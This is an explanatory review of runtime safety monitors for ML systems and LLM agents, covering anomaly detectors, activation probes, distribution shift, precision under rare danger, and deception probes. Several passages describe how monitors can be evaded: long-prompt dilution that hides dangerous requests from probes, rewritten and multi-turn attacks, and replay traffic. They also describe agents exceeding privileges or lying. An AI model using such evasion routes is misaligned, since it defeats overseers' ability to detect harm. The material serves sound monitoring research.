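# When runtime safety monitors stop being valid, and how to detect it

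## What a runtime monitor is and what it takes for granted

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system while it runs and raises an alarm when the system seems to violate a safety condition. In driverless cars and drones, the monitor runs alongside the software that interprets camera images. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes its job as detecting hazardous errors and alerting the rest of the system. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots, a monitor may read users' requests, the model's replies, or the actions of an agent. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a mail client or a web browser.

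Developers use monitors because testing before release can't cover every situation a system will meet. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, treats monitoring as an extension of testing into the period of use. Testing the monitor itself has the same limit. Its developers fitted it to certain data and measured its performance in a certain operating context, meaning everything the measured performance depends on: the inputs, the monitored model, the settings, and how common the dangerous cases are. If the context changes, the measurement may no longer hold, even though the monitor can keep running. Operators therefore need a validity check, which tests whether the monitor still applies, in addition to the monitor's check on the system.

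### From observation to response

Suppose a user asks Gemini, Google's language model, for a program that exploits a flaw in a company's server. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe monitors for requests of this kind, and the simplest of them shows the whole chain. The *observation* is the user's prompt, which the model handles as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). While processing the prompt, the model computes a long vector of numbers for each token at each of its layers. These numbers are its activations. The monitor takes the vectors from one layer near the middle of the model as its *features*. To get a *score*, it multiplies each token's vector by a fixed vector of weights, averages the results over all tokens, adds a constant and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. For n tokens with activations x₁ to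 xₙ,

score = σ( (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b )

where σ is the squeezing function (the sigmoid). The developers have chosen w and b beforehand so that known attacks score high and known harmless prompts score low. If the score exceeds a *threshold*, the monitor raises an *alarm*, and the alarm sets off a *response*.

Besides refusing, the system may stop the reply, pass the case to a person, or call in a slower and better monitor. Kramár and colleagues tried the last option by setting two thresholds and sending only the prompts that scored between them to a second language model. The second model judged fewer than one prompt in ten, and the two monitors together still missed fewer attacks than the second model did alone.

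Many monitors repeat the chain as events unfold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested one such design in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. A second model rescores the safety of an answer at each new step, and the monitor raises the alarm as soon as the score drops below the threshold. The timing of the alarm then matters as well as its correctness. When the monitor was used to catch wrong solutions to mathematics problems, the alarm came about halfway through the solution on average.

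The monitor never has the truth to compare with at any point in this chain. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) contrasts this with conventional software, where a monitor can often read the program's state and compare it with the specification. A car's perception system has no direct access to whether a pedestrian is really there, so the monitor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a second sensor, the laws of physics, consistency between frames, or the internal workings of the network. Its score is a proxy for danger, and the relationship between the two is based on past data.

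### Anomaly detectors, classifiers and probes

An anomaly detector starts from a record of normal behaviour and flags whatever departs from it. Cheng and colleagues describe a simple version that records the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's value over the training data, then flags any input that drives the neuron more than three standard deviations from the mean. Anomaly detectors need no examples of danger, so they are useful where dangerous cases are scarce or nobody can foresee them. But because they measure only how unusual an input is, they can also flag new inputs that are harmless.

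A classifier learns from labelled examples of dangerous and harmless cases. One example is Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to moderate content. Given a conversation, it produces a probability that the conversation is safe. Developers can also skip the training and give a general-purpose language model written instructions for judging each case.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a neural network's internal activations, as in the Gemini example. *GateWatch* (2026), which presents a system for running many probes at once, notes that a probe can use much less compute than a second language model because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, they report that these probes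 used about a million times less compute than medium-sized language models that performed comparably. Because a probe relies on the monitored model's own activations, its weights fit only that model.

### Measuring a monitor

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and recall is the share of dangerous cases it flags. Moving the threshold so that the monitor flags more cases raises both rates, or at least lowers neither. The monitor's operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use.

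Researchers often compare monitors without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A high AUROC does not guarantee good performance at the threshold an operator chooses. The AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, but when an operator can tolerate few false alarms, the threshold depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an agent for signs that it was about to carry out an attacker's instructions hidden in the data it had just read. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts. Yet at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the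 38 test cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in ten attempts. The sample was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance. The larger study by McKenzie and colleagues found a similar but less extreme result. Their chosen probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

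### The same monitor in different contexts

Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on how common danger is. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, does, and precision decides how much of an analyst's time goes to waste. If π is the share of cases that are dangerous, then

precision = π × recall / ( π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate ).

The table applies the formula to one monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Each row has 100 dangerous cases and a different number of harmless ones.

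| Context | Harmless cases | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set, 1 in 2 dangerous | 100 | 90 | 1 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 dangerous | 9,900 | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 dangerous | 999,900 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

So where danger is rare, more than 99% of the alarms from a monitor that looks nearly flawless on a balanced test are false, even though its weights and threshold are unchanged. People tend to overlook this when they judge such figures intuitively, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) worked out the consequences for computer security. A small network might log a million records a day, about twenty of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds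 of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, some 98% would be false, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond.

Tests of current monitors often hide the problem because they contain a high proportion of attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They also calculated what precision their own detector, which had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, would have if 2% of sessions were attacks. The result was 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every true one.

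A monitor's false-positive rate also depends on the mix of harmless sessions it sees. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A new group of users with odd but innocent habits can therefore raise the false-positive rate.

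Longer tasks have a similar effect. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, Gao calculates that the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the checks are independent. An agent that takes on longer tasks will therefore trigger more false alarms per task, even if each check is as accurate as before.

How much a monitor's errors matter depends on what happens when it raises an alarm. A false alarm that blocks a customer does more harm than one that sends a conversation to a second monitor. McKenzie and colleagues judged that their probes should not act alone where false alarms directly affect users, but could be effective as a first filter with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%.

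### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to fit or test a monitor and the data it receives in use. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the relation between an input x and its correct label y (here "dangerous" or "harmless") has changed.

A covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the distribution of labels for a given input, p(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives changes in brightness and contrast as an example. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at dusk as at noon, but the pixels differ, so a monitor built using only noon images may score the dusk images wrongly.

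In a label shift, also called prior probability shift, the frequency of dangerous cases, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. The rows of the table above differ in this way. Recall and the false-positive rate are the same in every row, while precision drops sharply.

A concept shift changes the relation between input and label, p(y|x), while the inputs stay the same. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), it can occur when classes depend on a frame of reference. Suppose a company forbids its agent to send customer records to a supplier that used to receive them. The action looks the same as last week, and the monitor gives it the same score, but it is now a violation. Inspecting the inputs alone cannot reveal such a shift.

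In the last kind, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls semantic shift, inputs come from classes that were absent from the training data. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of them, it gave some digit a probability of at least 0.95. An input is called out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data used to fit a model or monitor, though researchers have not agreed on how different it must be.

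Real changes rarely involve only one kind of shift. Launching a product in a new country brings new languages and probably a different share of attacks at once, and Naveed and colleagues note that label shift rarely occurs without other changes. Terms also vary, and their review uses "label drift" for changes in the model's predictions, which operators can observe, whereas the true labels are often missing at run time.

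### What a monitor assumes

Each link in the chain depends on a condition that held during testing. The most obvious condition is that the inputs are familiar. Schirmer and colleagues use a labelled sample to choose their threshold, with a mathematical guarantee on the false alarm rate that holds only if the sample and the deployment data come from the same distribution. Developers can write down the conditions of use as an operational design domain, but Cheng and colleagues observe that this domain often exists only implicitly, in the choice of training data.

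The monitored model also has to stay the same. Guerin and colleagues stress that their performance figures for a monitor hold only for one model in one domain, and don't guarantee how the same monitoring method will perform elsewhere. This dependence is clearest for a probe, because its weights stay fixed while new model weights change the activations it takes as input. Those activations may no longer carry the same information.

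A threshold must also keep working as it did when the developers set it. In Gao's agent experiment, thresholds intended to produce a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20% on the test tasks, even though the agent's model, the monitors and the thresholds had not changed. The gap can widen when the model itself changes.

A monitor must also keep up with the system it monitors. A car's perception system may process ten images a second, so if a monitor needs one second to notice a missed pedestrian, the system processes ten more images before the car brakes. For language models, the limit is more often computing power, because an external monitor of the kind Schirmer and colleagues studied runs a second model at every step. A monitor that kept up in the laboratory may fall behind under real workloads.

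Finally, a monitor depends on receiving its input. Naveed and colleagues list common problems in deployed machine-learning systems, including missing values, wrong formats, corrupted data and failures in the software that moves data between components. A monitor like the Gemini probe raises an alarm only when a score crosses the threshold. If the activations never reach the probe, there is no score, and unless someone has built a separate check for that case, operators see the same thing as when no score crosses the threshold.

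## Anomaly detectors and their baseline of normal behaviour

An anomaly detector's baseline is the record of normal behaviour it works from. Developers fit a one-class detector to a single class of cases, the healthy records, so every alarm depends on whose records they used and when those records date from.

### Fitting on healthy data alone

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) built one of the simplest possible one-class detectors to find Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, on a small Wi-Fi network. They counted the packets in ten-second windows of clean traffic and calculated the lower and upper quartiles of the counts, Q₁ and Q₃. The detector flagged any later window with a count below Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) or above Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁). They used no attack traffic to set these limits.

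With several features, developers need a way to combine them, and many use the Mahalanobis distance. They estimate the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features over healthy data, as *LLM as Detector* (2026) does for rows of a data table, and score a new observation x as

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ).

For a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For two or more, it also takes into account how the features vary together. Suppose an agent's healthy runs average 10 tool calls with a standard deviation of 2, and 30 seconds with a standard deviation of 6. The two features have a correlation of 0.9, because more calls take more time. A run with 14 calls and 42 seconds is two standard deviations above the mean on both features, and its distance is about 2.1. A run with 14 calls in only 18 seconds is also two standard deviations from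 the mean on both, but its distance is about 8.9, because healthy runs almost never combine many calls with so little time. The distance would be the same whether every call was failing immediately or someone had installed a faster server.

A simpler version divides each feature by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the change in a language model's activations from one layer to the next. The division magnifies deviations in the dimensions that barely vary during healthy processing, where misbehaviour shows most clearly. It also magnifies estimation errors, so if a small healthy sample makes a feature look steadier than it is, ordinary new cases will score as far from normal. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*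 (2026), a study of inspection robots, the Mahalanobis distance was the most accurate score for detecting out-of-distribution cases but was prone to overfitting the calibration set.

### Adding up small deviations

Some failures develop gradually, and no single observation is far from the mean. For such cases E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954 as a tool for quality control. Let z_t be the deviation at step t from the healthy mean, in standard deviations. The one-sided version starts from S_0 = 0 and computes

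S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k).

In JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts*, the documentation of a statistics program, k is the "reference value", and the chart signals a change when S_t exceeds a second constant, h. While the process is healthy, z_t averages zero and subtracting k keeps pulling the sum down. The maximum stops the sum from going below zero, so a long quiet period can't delay a later alarm. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, seven steps might go like this:

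| Step | z_t | S_(t−1) + z_t − k | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 (alarm) |

A rule that flags single values more than three standard deviations from the mean would have flagged none of these steps.

The same accumulation makes CUSUM prone to false alarms when the baseline is out of date. Suppose an operator moves the system to a slower server, and every step now takes one standard deviation longer. Then z_t is about 1 even when nothing is wrong, so the sum grows by about 0.5 per step and passes 4 at around the ninth step of every run that lasts that long. But a dangerous change that raises z_t by only 0.3 on average is smaller than k, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero and an alarm comes only by chance.

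### Unusual and dangerous are different properties

An anomaly detector classifies an observation as abnormal if it differs from the deployment's records in the features that someone chose to record. It can therefore flag harmless observations and miss dangerous ones that resemble the records.

A harmless change in normal behaviour can raise alarms. Researchers call such a change normality shift or normality drift, and *AI for DevSecOps* (2024), a review of AI in software development and operations, lists it among the field's challenges. *CAShift* (2025) measured its effect on detectors that look for attacks in the logs of cloud systems. The best model was almost perfect under most kinds of shift, but its performance dropped significantly when the cloud architecture changed. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) note that normal network traffic changes with new devices,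 applications and protocols, and with the daily rhythm of office hours. They add that traffic that is anomalous on one network may be benign on another.

An anomaly detector raises no alarm when a danger resembles normal operation. In a replay attack, the attacker reuses recorded harmless traffic to carry malicious interactions. The statistics of that traffic therefore match the baseline, and the only remaining evidence is which machines communicate and how often. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) recommends including replay attacks in tests.

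An intruder who is already active while the developers record the baseline can evade the detector even more easily, because the baseline then includes the intrusion as normal behaviour. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that even experts may struggle to verify whether traffic is malicious, so developers can't always confirm their assumption that the baseline contains only healthy data.

### Network anomaly detectors outside the laboratory

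Computer security has the longest experience with these problems. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators so rarely used machine-learning anomaly detectors on real networks, despite years of good results in research papers. They attributed this to the task more than to any particular algorithm. A missed intrusion can be disastrous, and every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Traffic also varies so much that it is hard to define a stable baseline of normal behaviour. An alarm indicates that traffic is unusual, but the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. The lack of good public data also makes it hard to find out in advance how well a detector will work.

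Later work mostly supports them. Goldschmidt and Chudá attribute most of these issues to lasting properties of computer networks and security, and they report that only a fraction of monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s. Most of the 89 public datasets they reviewed contain traffic emulated in a testbed, which tends to be simpler than real traffic. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences. More than half relied at least partly on laboratory-only evaluation without discussing the practical limits enough.

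Arp and colleagues used their packet-counting rule for Mirai to show how misleading such conditions can be, not to recommend it as a defence. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets. Kitsune, a detector that feeds 115 features per packet to an ensemble of neural networks, caught 88.2%. In the recording, all harmless activity seemed to stop when the attack began, and the attack conspicuously changed the traffic volume. In a real network, the attack would probably be a tiny part of the traffic, so a good score on this recording is weak evidence of how useful either detector would be in practice.

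Zhao and Hassan examined five recent detectors that represent a network as a graph of communicating machines, and many of their findings concern the threshold. Two of the detectors set it at a percentile of the anomaly scores in a random sample of training events. When Zhao and Hassan repeated this with ten random seeds and changed nothing else, the recall of one detector on one dataset varied by 70.4 percentage points. Another detector took its threshold from the labelled test events, which an operator can't do in advance. When they instead set that threshold on the first half of the period after training and kept it for the second half, the share of attack campaigns with at least one detected event fell from 59.6% to zero on one dataset. On another, recall stayed the same but the false-positive rate rose by 34.7 points.

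Only one of the five detectors used test events in this way, so the fall to zero can't be generalised to the whole field. But it shows that a threshold can fail even on the same network, since an earlier part of the recording was a poor guide to a later part.

Detectors trained on labelled attacks also depend on a particular network. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes an earlier test of four classifiers that were nearly perfect on their own dataset but no better than chance on variants of it.

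### A baseline for language-model agents

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies one-class monitoring to agents. An agent may fail by repeating the same step endlessly, drifting away from its goal, running into one tool error after another, or carrying on with corrupted data. The study covers 2,823 agent runs in 25 datasets. The agents used three software frameworks and four models: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey injected most of the failures in order to know the step at which each one began.

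The monitor needs no access to the model's weights or activations. It turns each step into a vector of at least 43 numbers in three channels, which describe the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and the action (for example the tool, the time taken and any error). A small recurrent neural network then predicts the next step's vector. The network's internal connections are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the final layer, uses only data from healthy runs, and takes 1.7 seconds.

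At each step, the monitor divides its prediction error by the typical error on held-out healthy runs. It standardises this measure of surprise and adds it to a cumulative sum (CUSUM). The monitor keeps a separate sum for each of the three channels and uses the largest, because a change confined to the four uncertainty numbers would disappear in an overall average. Dubey sets the threshold so that a chosen share of healthy validation runs, the false-alarm budget, would exceed it.

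With a baseline from its own deployment, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of looping runs, depending on the dataset. It caught at most 20% of runs in which a tool returned the wrong document, an error after which the agent can keep working normally.

Dubey then calibrated the monitor on Qwen 2.5 and used it on Llama 3.1, with matching tasks, tools and injected failures. The monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Against the Qwen baseline, Llama's healthy runs scored about as anomalous as its failures. A new threshold would not have fixed this, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885, which shows that the failures were detectable in Llama's behaviour and that the Qwen baseline had caused the poor result.

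The monitor's performance also fell to chance when the larger Qwen model was replaced with the smaller one. That result is harder to interpret, because the AUROC was only 0.556 even after recalibration, so the smaller model's failures may be hard to detect. Dubey concludes that the baseline has to come from the exact conditions of use, including the tools, the response times and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. But matching the conditions may not be enough. At a high temperature, the monitor still raised alarms on 36% of healthy episodes when its baseline came from runs at that temperature.

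The monitor was also tested on benchmarks from other research groups. On AFTraj-2K, with 1,111 healthy runs and 771 failures, it reached an AUROC of 0.745 but detected only 4.8% of the failures at the 5% false-alarm budget, about as many as picking 5% of the runs at random would have caught. One reason is that in 61% of the failures the run ended within three steps of the first fault, too soon for the sums to build up, and the monitor detected none of these. It detected 51% of the failures where at least nine steps remained, but there were only 53 of them. On a second benchmark, ATBench, the AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.779, but the monitor detected 31% of the unsafe runs.

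### Checks that need no baseline

Dubey responds to the burden of recalibration by verifying some things directly. Suppose the tools return expenses of 120, 80 and 45 dollars, and the agent reports a total of 255. One check adds up the results, gets 245 and flags the run. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. A third compares each tool result with the forms the tool can return. None of these checks needs healthy records or a threshold.

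On the same episodes, the check on totals caught 60% of failures, or 96% when combined with the check on required calls, and flagged none of 63 healthy runs. The anomaly monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 of the 63. This comparison favours the checks, because Dubey wrote them after inspecting failures in those runs. In a fairer test on 120 new episodes, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and flagged none of 64 healthy runs.

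The checks, again unchanged, caught all 110 failures on Llama 3.1 and flagged none of the 10 healthy runs. With only 10 healthy runs, a true false-positive rate of up to about 26% is compatible with that result at 95% confidence. But there is good reason to expect the checks to carry over between models, because the correct sum of three expenses doesn't depend on which model adds them.

The checks rely on someone specifying which calls a task requires and which forms a tool's results can take. If a supplier changes a tool's output format, the third check could flag healthy results until someone updates the check.

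These checks also miss several kinds of failure. If a tool returns a wrong but plausible price, adding up the results reproduces the error, and Dubey notes that detecting it requires an external reference. A further check, which traces each figure the agent uses back to a tool result, caught six of eleven invented inputs in a test designed to provoke them. Goal drift may leave every tool result valid, and the check on result formats caught none of it. A second language model acting as judge recognised all 21 cases of goal drift in one test but only 18% of the cases with corrupted data, and it requires a model call each time. Every monitor of step-by-step surprise also missed goal drift when it was slow.

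Many tasks have no total to recompute, and an agent can do something dangerous without making an error. If it sent an attacker a correct list of customers, checks on arithmetic and formatting would pass. A record of normal behaviour is still useful in such cases. On ATBench, the anomaly monitor caught 51% of the runs in which an agent took actions with more privileges than it should have had.

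## Classifiers and activation probes on unfamiliar inputs

Classifiers and activation probes learn from labelled examples of harmless and dangerous cases, so unlike anomaly detectors, they don't necessarily flag an input just because it is unusual. But they learn whatever features separated the two groups of examples, so they can miss a dangerous input that lacks those features or flag a harmless one that has them. Sometimes a longer prompt is enough to cause these errors.

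### From token scores to a prompt score

A probe computes a number for each token and then combines the numbers into one score, a step known as pooling. The simple Gemini probe described earlier takes the mean. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, of which 50 belong to a dangerous request and score +4 each, and the other 50 are harmless and score −1 each. The mean is (50 × 4 − 50 × 1) / 100 = +1.5, so a threshold of 0 catches the request. If the same request sits among 99,950 harmless tokens, the mean is (200 − 99,950) / 100,000, or about −1. This is almost the same score as a prompt with no dangerous request would get, so the probe misses it.

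An attention probe replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. It learns one vector, q, that determines how much each token counts, and another, v, that determines the token's own score. If y₁ to yₙ are the tokens' activations (in the Gemini study, after a small neural network has transformed them), then

score = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ).

This helps less as prompts get longer. Suppose the probe gives each dangerous token 100 times the weight of a harmless one. In the short prompt, the dangerous tokens have 99% of the total weight. In the long one they have less than 5%, because there are 1,999 harmless tokens for each dangerous one. To keep the long prompt's score above 0, the weight ratio would have to be about 500, and for a prompt of a million tokens, about 5,000. A probe trained only on short prompts is unlikely to learn such ratios, since a ratio of 100 already gives nearly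 the full score.

A third method averages the scores within every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. If the dangerous tokens are next to each other, the length of the rest of the prompt makes no difference.

| Pooling method | 100 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +1.50 | −1.00 |
| Attention, dangerous tokens weighted 100 to 1 | +3.95 | −0.76 |
| Highest ten-token average | +4.00 | +4.00 |

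Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, because every additional token is another chance for a harmless prompt to score high by accident. Suppose a probe flags a prompt whenever any single token exceeds the threshold, and one harmless token in a million does so. A harmless prompt of 100 tokens then has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm. With 900,000 tokens the chance is about 59%, if the tokens are independent. Averaging over a window reduces false alarms, since several neighbouring tokens have to score high together.

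### The Gemini probes on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues measured both effects on probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short single prompts. They kept the training, validation and test prompts separate and made them differ in kind. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts in the training set came from one Google product, and those in the validation and test sets came from another. Long prompts appeared only in the test set, where the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

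They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of the error rates on the validation set. The false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts had a weight of 50 and the share of missed attacks a weight of 5, because real attacks are rare and false alarms would affect many users. They also trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. The validation attacks and harmless prompts were all short, so neither the choice of threshold nor the choice of probe version took long prompts into account.

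The table gives the test results for five probes and for two Gemini models that judged each prompt by written instructions.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
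| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Much as expected from the worked example, the linear and attention probes rarely flagged long prompts, whether harmful or harmless. The linear probe's results may understate what a linear probe can do, because Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training procedure for larger probes. On other datasets, their linear probe did worse than an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. Poor tuning can't explain the attention probe's misses, because that probe detected short attacks well but still missed most long ones.

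MultiMax takes the highest token score from each of several learned scoring vectors, called heads, and adds these scores up. The version in the table missed no long attacks, but its false-positive rate rose from 1.1% on ordinary short prompts to 82.1% on long ones. Another variant, trained with attention but run with the maximum, also missed none and flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. With a threshold that suited short prompts, both probes were of little use on long ones.

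The most direct remedy is to train on long prompts. This worked but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory and have to move in and out during training. The rolling-window probe achieved similar results after training only on short prompts. It computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. Kramár and colleagues singled out this design after comparing results on the test set, so the reported results may slightly overstate its performance.

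Passing uncertain cases to a language model, the two-threshold arrangement described earlier, also helped. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second monitor, this arrangement cost about a fiftieth as much as having Flash judge every prompt. It was also more accurate than Flash alone, but that lead is uncertain because the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, provide independent support for passing on cases near the threshold. They studied language models that refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it word by word, and found that a linear probe classified prompts worse the more often their scores came close to the threshold during these steps. The gap in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, reached about 30 points between the prompts whose scores came close most often and those whose scores did so least often.

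But this arrangement can't help if the first probe is confidently wrong. In the worked example, the diluted prompt scores about −1, like any harmless prompt. If the system passes on only prompts that score between −0.5 and +0.5, the language model never receives the diluted one. The pooling method therefore has to work on long prompts before a second monitor can help with them.

No remedy handled every kind of change. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of those that a language model had rewritten to be less obvious. The attention probe with long prompts in its training set missed 29% and 36% of these attacks, respectively, so training on one kind of unfamiliar input did not make it reliable on the others. Another probe, which pools with a moving average, missed only 5% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn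 conversations about security. The language models also missed rewritten attacks, 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google still deployed probes based on this work with Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues present them as one layer of defence that does little to stop an attacker who adapts to it.

### High-stakes probes on new datasets

The probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic conversations from GPT-4o are among the better examples of transfer. Their mean AUROC was above 0.91 on six outside datasets, which included medical notes, mental-health conversations and requests to use software tools. Two of the six datasets were not used to choose the probe.

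The test was easier than real use in two ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could do well by learning GPT-4o's criteria for "high-stakes", although people who checked a sample largely agreed with the labels. McKenzie and colleagues also removed the conversations that GPT-4o rated as intermediate or labelled with low confidence, which a deployed probe would have to score.

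Their handwritten examples suggest what the probe had learned. It rated a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they deleted the word "emergency". Wording such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score when the stakes were high. A harmful request also scored lower when it appeared next to a harmless one about travel, which looks like small-scale dilution. These few examples can't establish how common such errors are.

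Adding 32 labelled conversations from the outside datasets improved the probes, and with more they outperformed a much larger language model working from written instructions. The artificial conversations still helped when combined with 256 real ones. An operator can therefore adapt a probe by labelling a few dozen cases, provided that the sample includes dangerous ones. McKenzie and colleagues used equal numbers of high- and low-stakes conversations, a balance that may be hard to achieve where danger is rare.

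### What deception probes detect

The text of a conversation usually shows whether it is high-stakes, but whether a model is lying depends on what it would otherwise hold to be true. Developers of deception probes therefore have to find training examples in which they know whether the model is lying. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard solution is to have a model produce the same statement under an honest instruction and a deceptive one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used such pairs in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), which McKenzie and colleagues cite as showing reliable detection across diverse datasets. However, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later evaluation by Kretschmar and colleagues (2026) found that these probes can fail to generalise.

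When a model is instructed to lie, its lies and honest answers come from different instructions, so a probe can separate them by recognising the instruction to lie. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) detected lies about the others with an AUROC of up to 1.000. But every lie came from a prompt that began with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. If so, the perfect score is not evidence that the probe can detect lies a model tells without such an invitation.

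Von Klinski and colleagues designed a test to separate these explanations. They collected 8,916 answers to factual questions from three language models, which answered both as a normal assistant and in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed the true and the false answer after the same role-play instruction, so that the instruction no longer indicated which answer was true. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly in this setup.

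To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers built three more datasets in which the false answer had a property that true answers usually have. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the result in square brackets. The correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong answer is in square ones, so a probe that has learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions scores the wrong answer higher. In the other two datasets, the false answer is the more likely continuation of the text or agrees with the beliefs of a fictional character. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

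Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, because the user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a role. This definition is debatable for the role-play results, since a model playing a flat-earther arguably isn't lying and a probe for lies would then be right not to flag it. The objection is much weaker for the bracket results, where the model isn't playing a role and the probe follows the wrong property. They also trained a new probe on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests. They designed it with these weaknesses in mind, so other misleading properties may still affect it.

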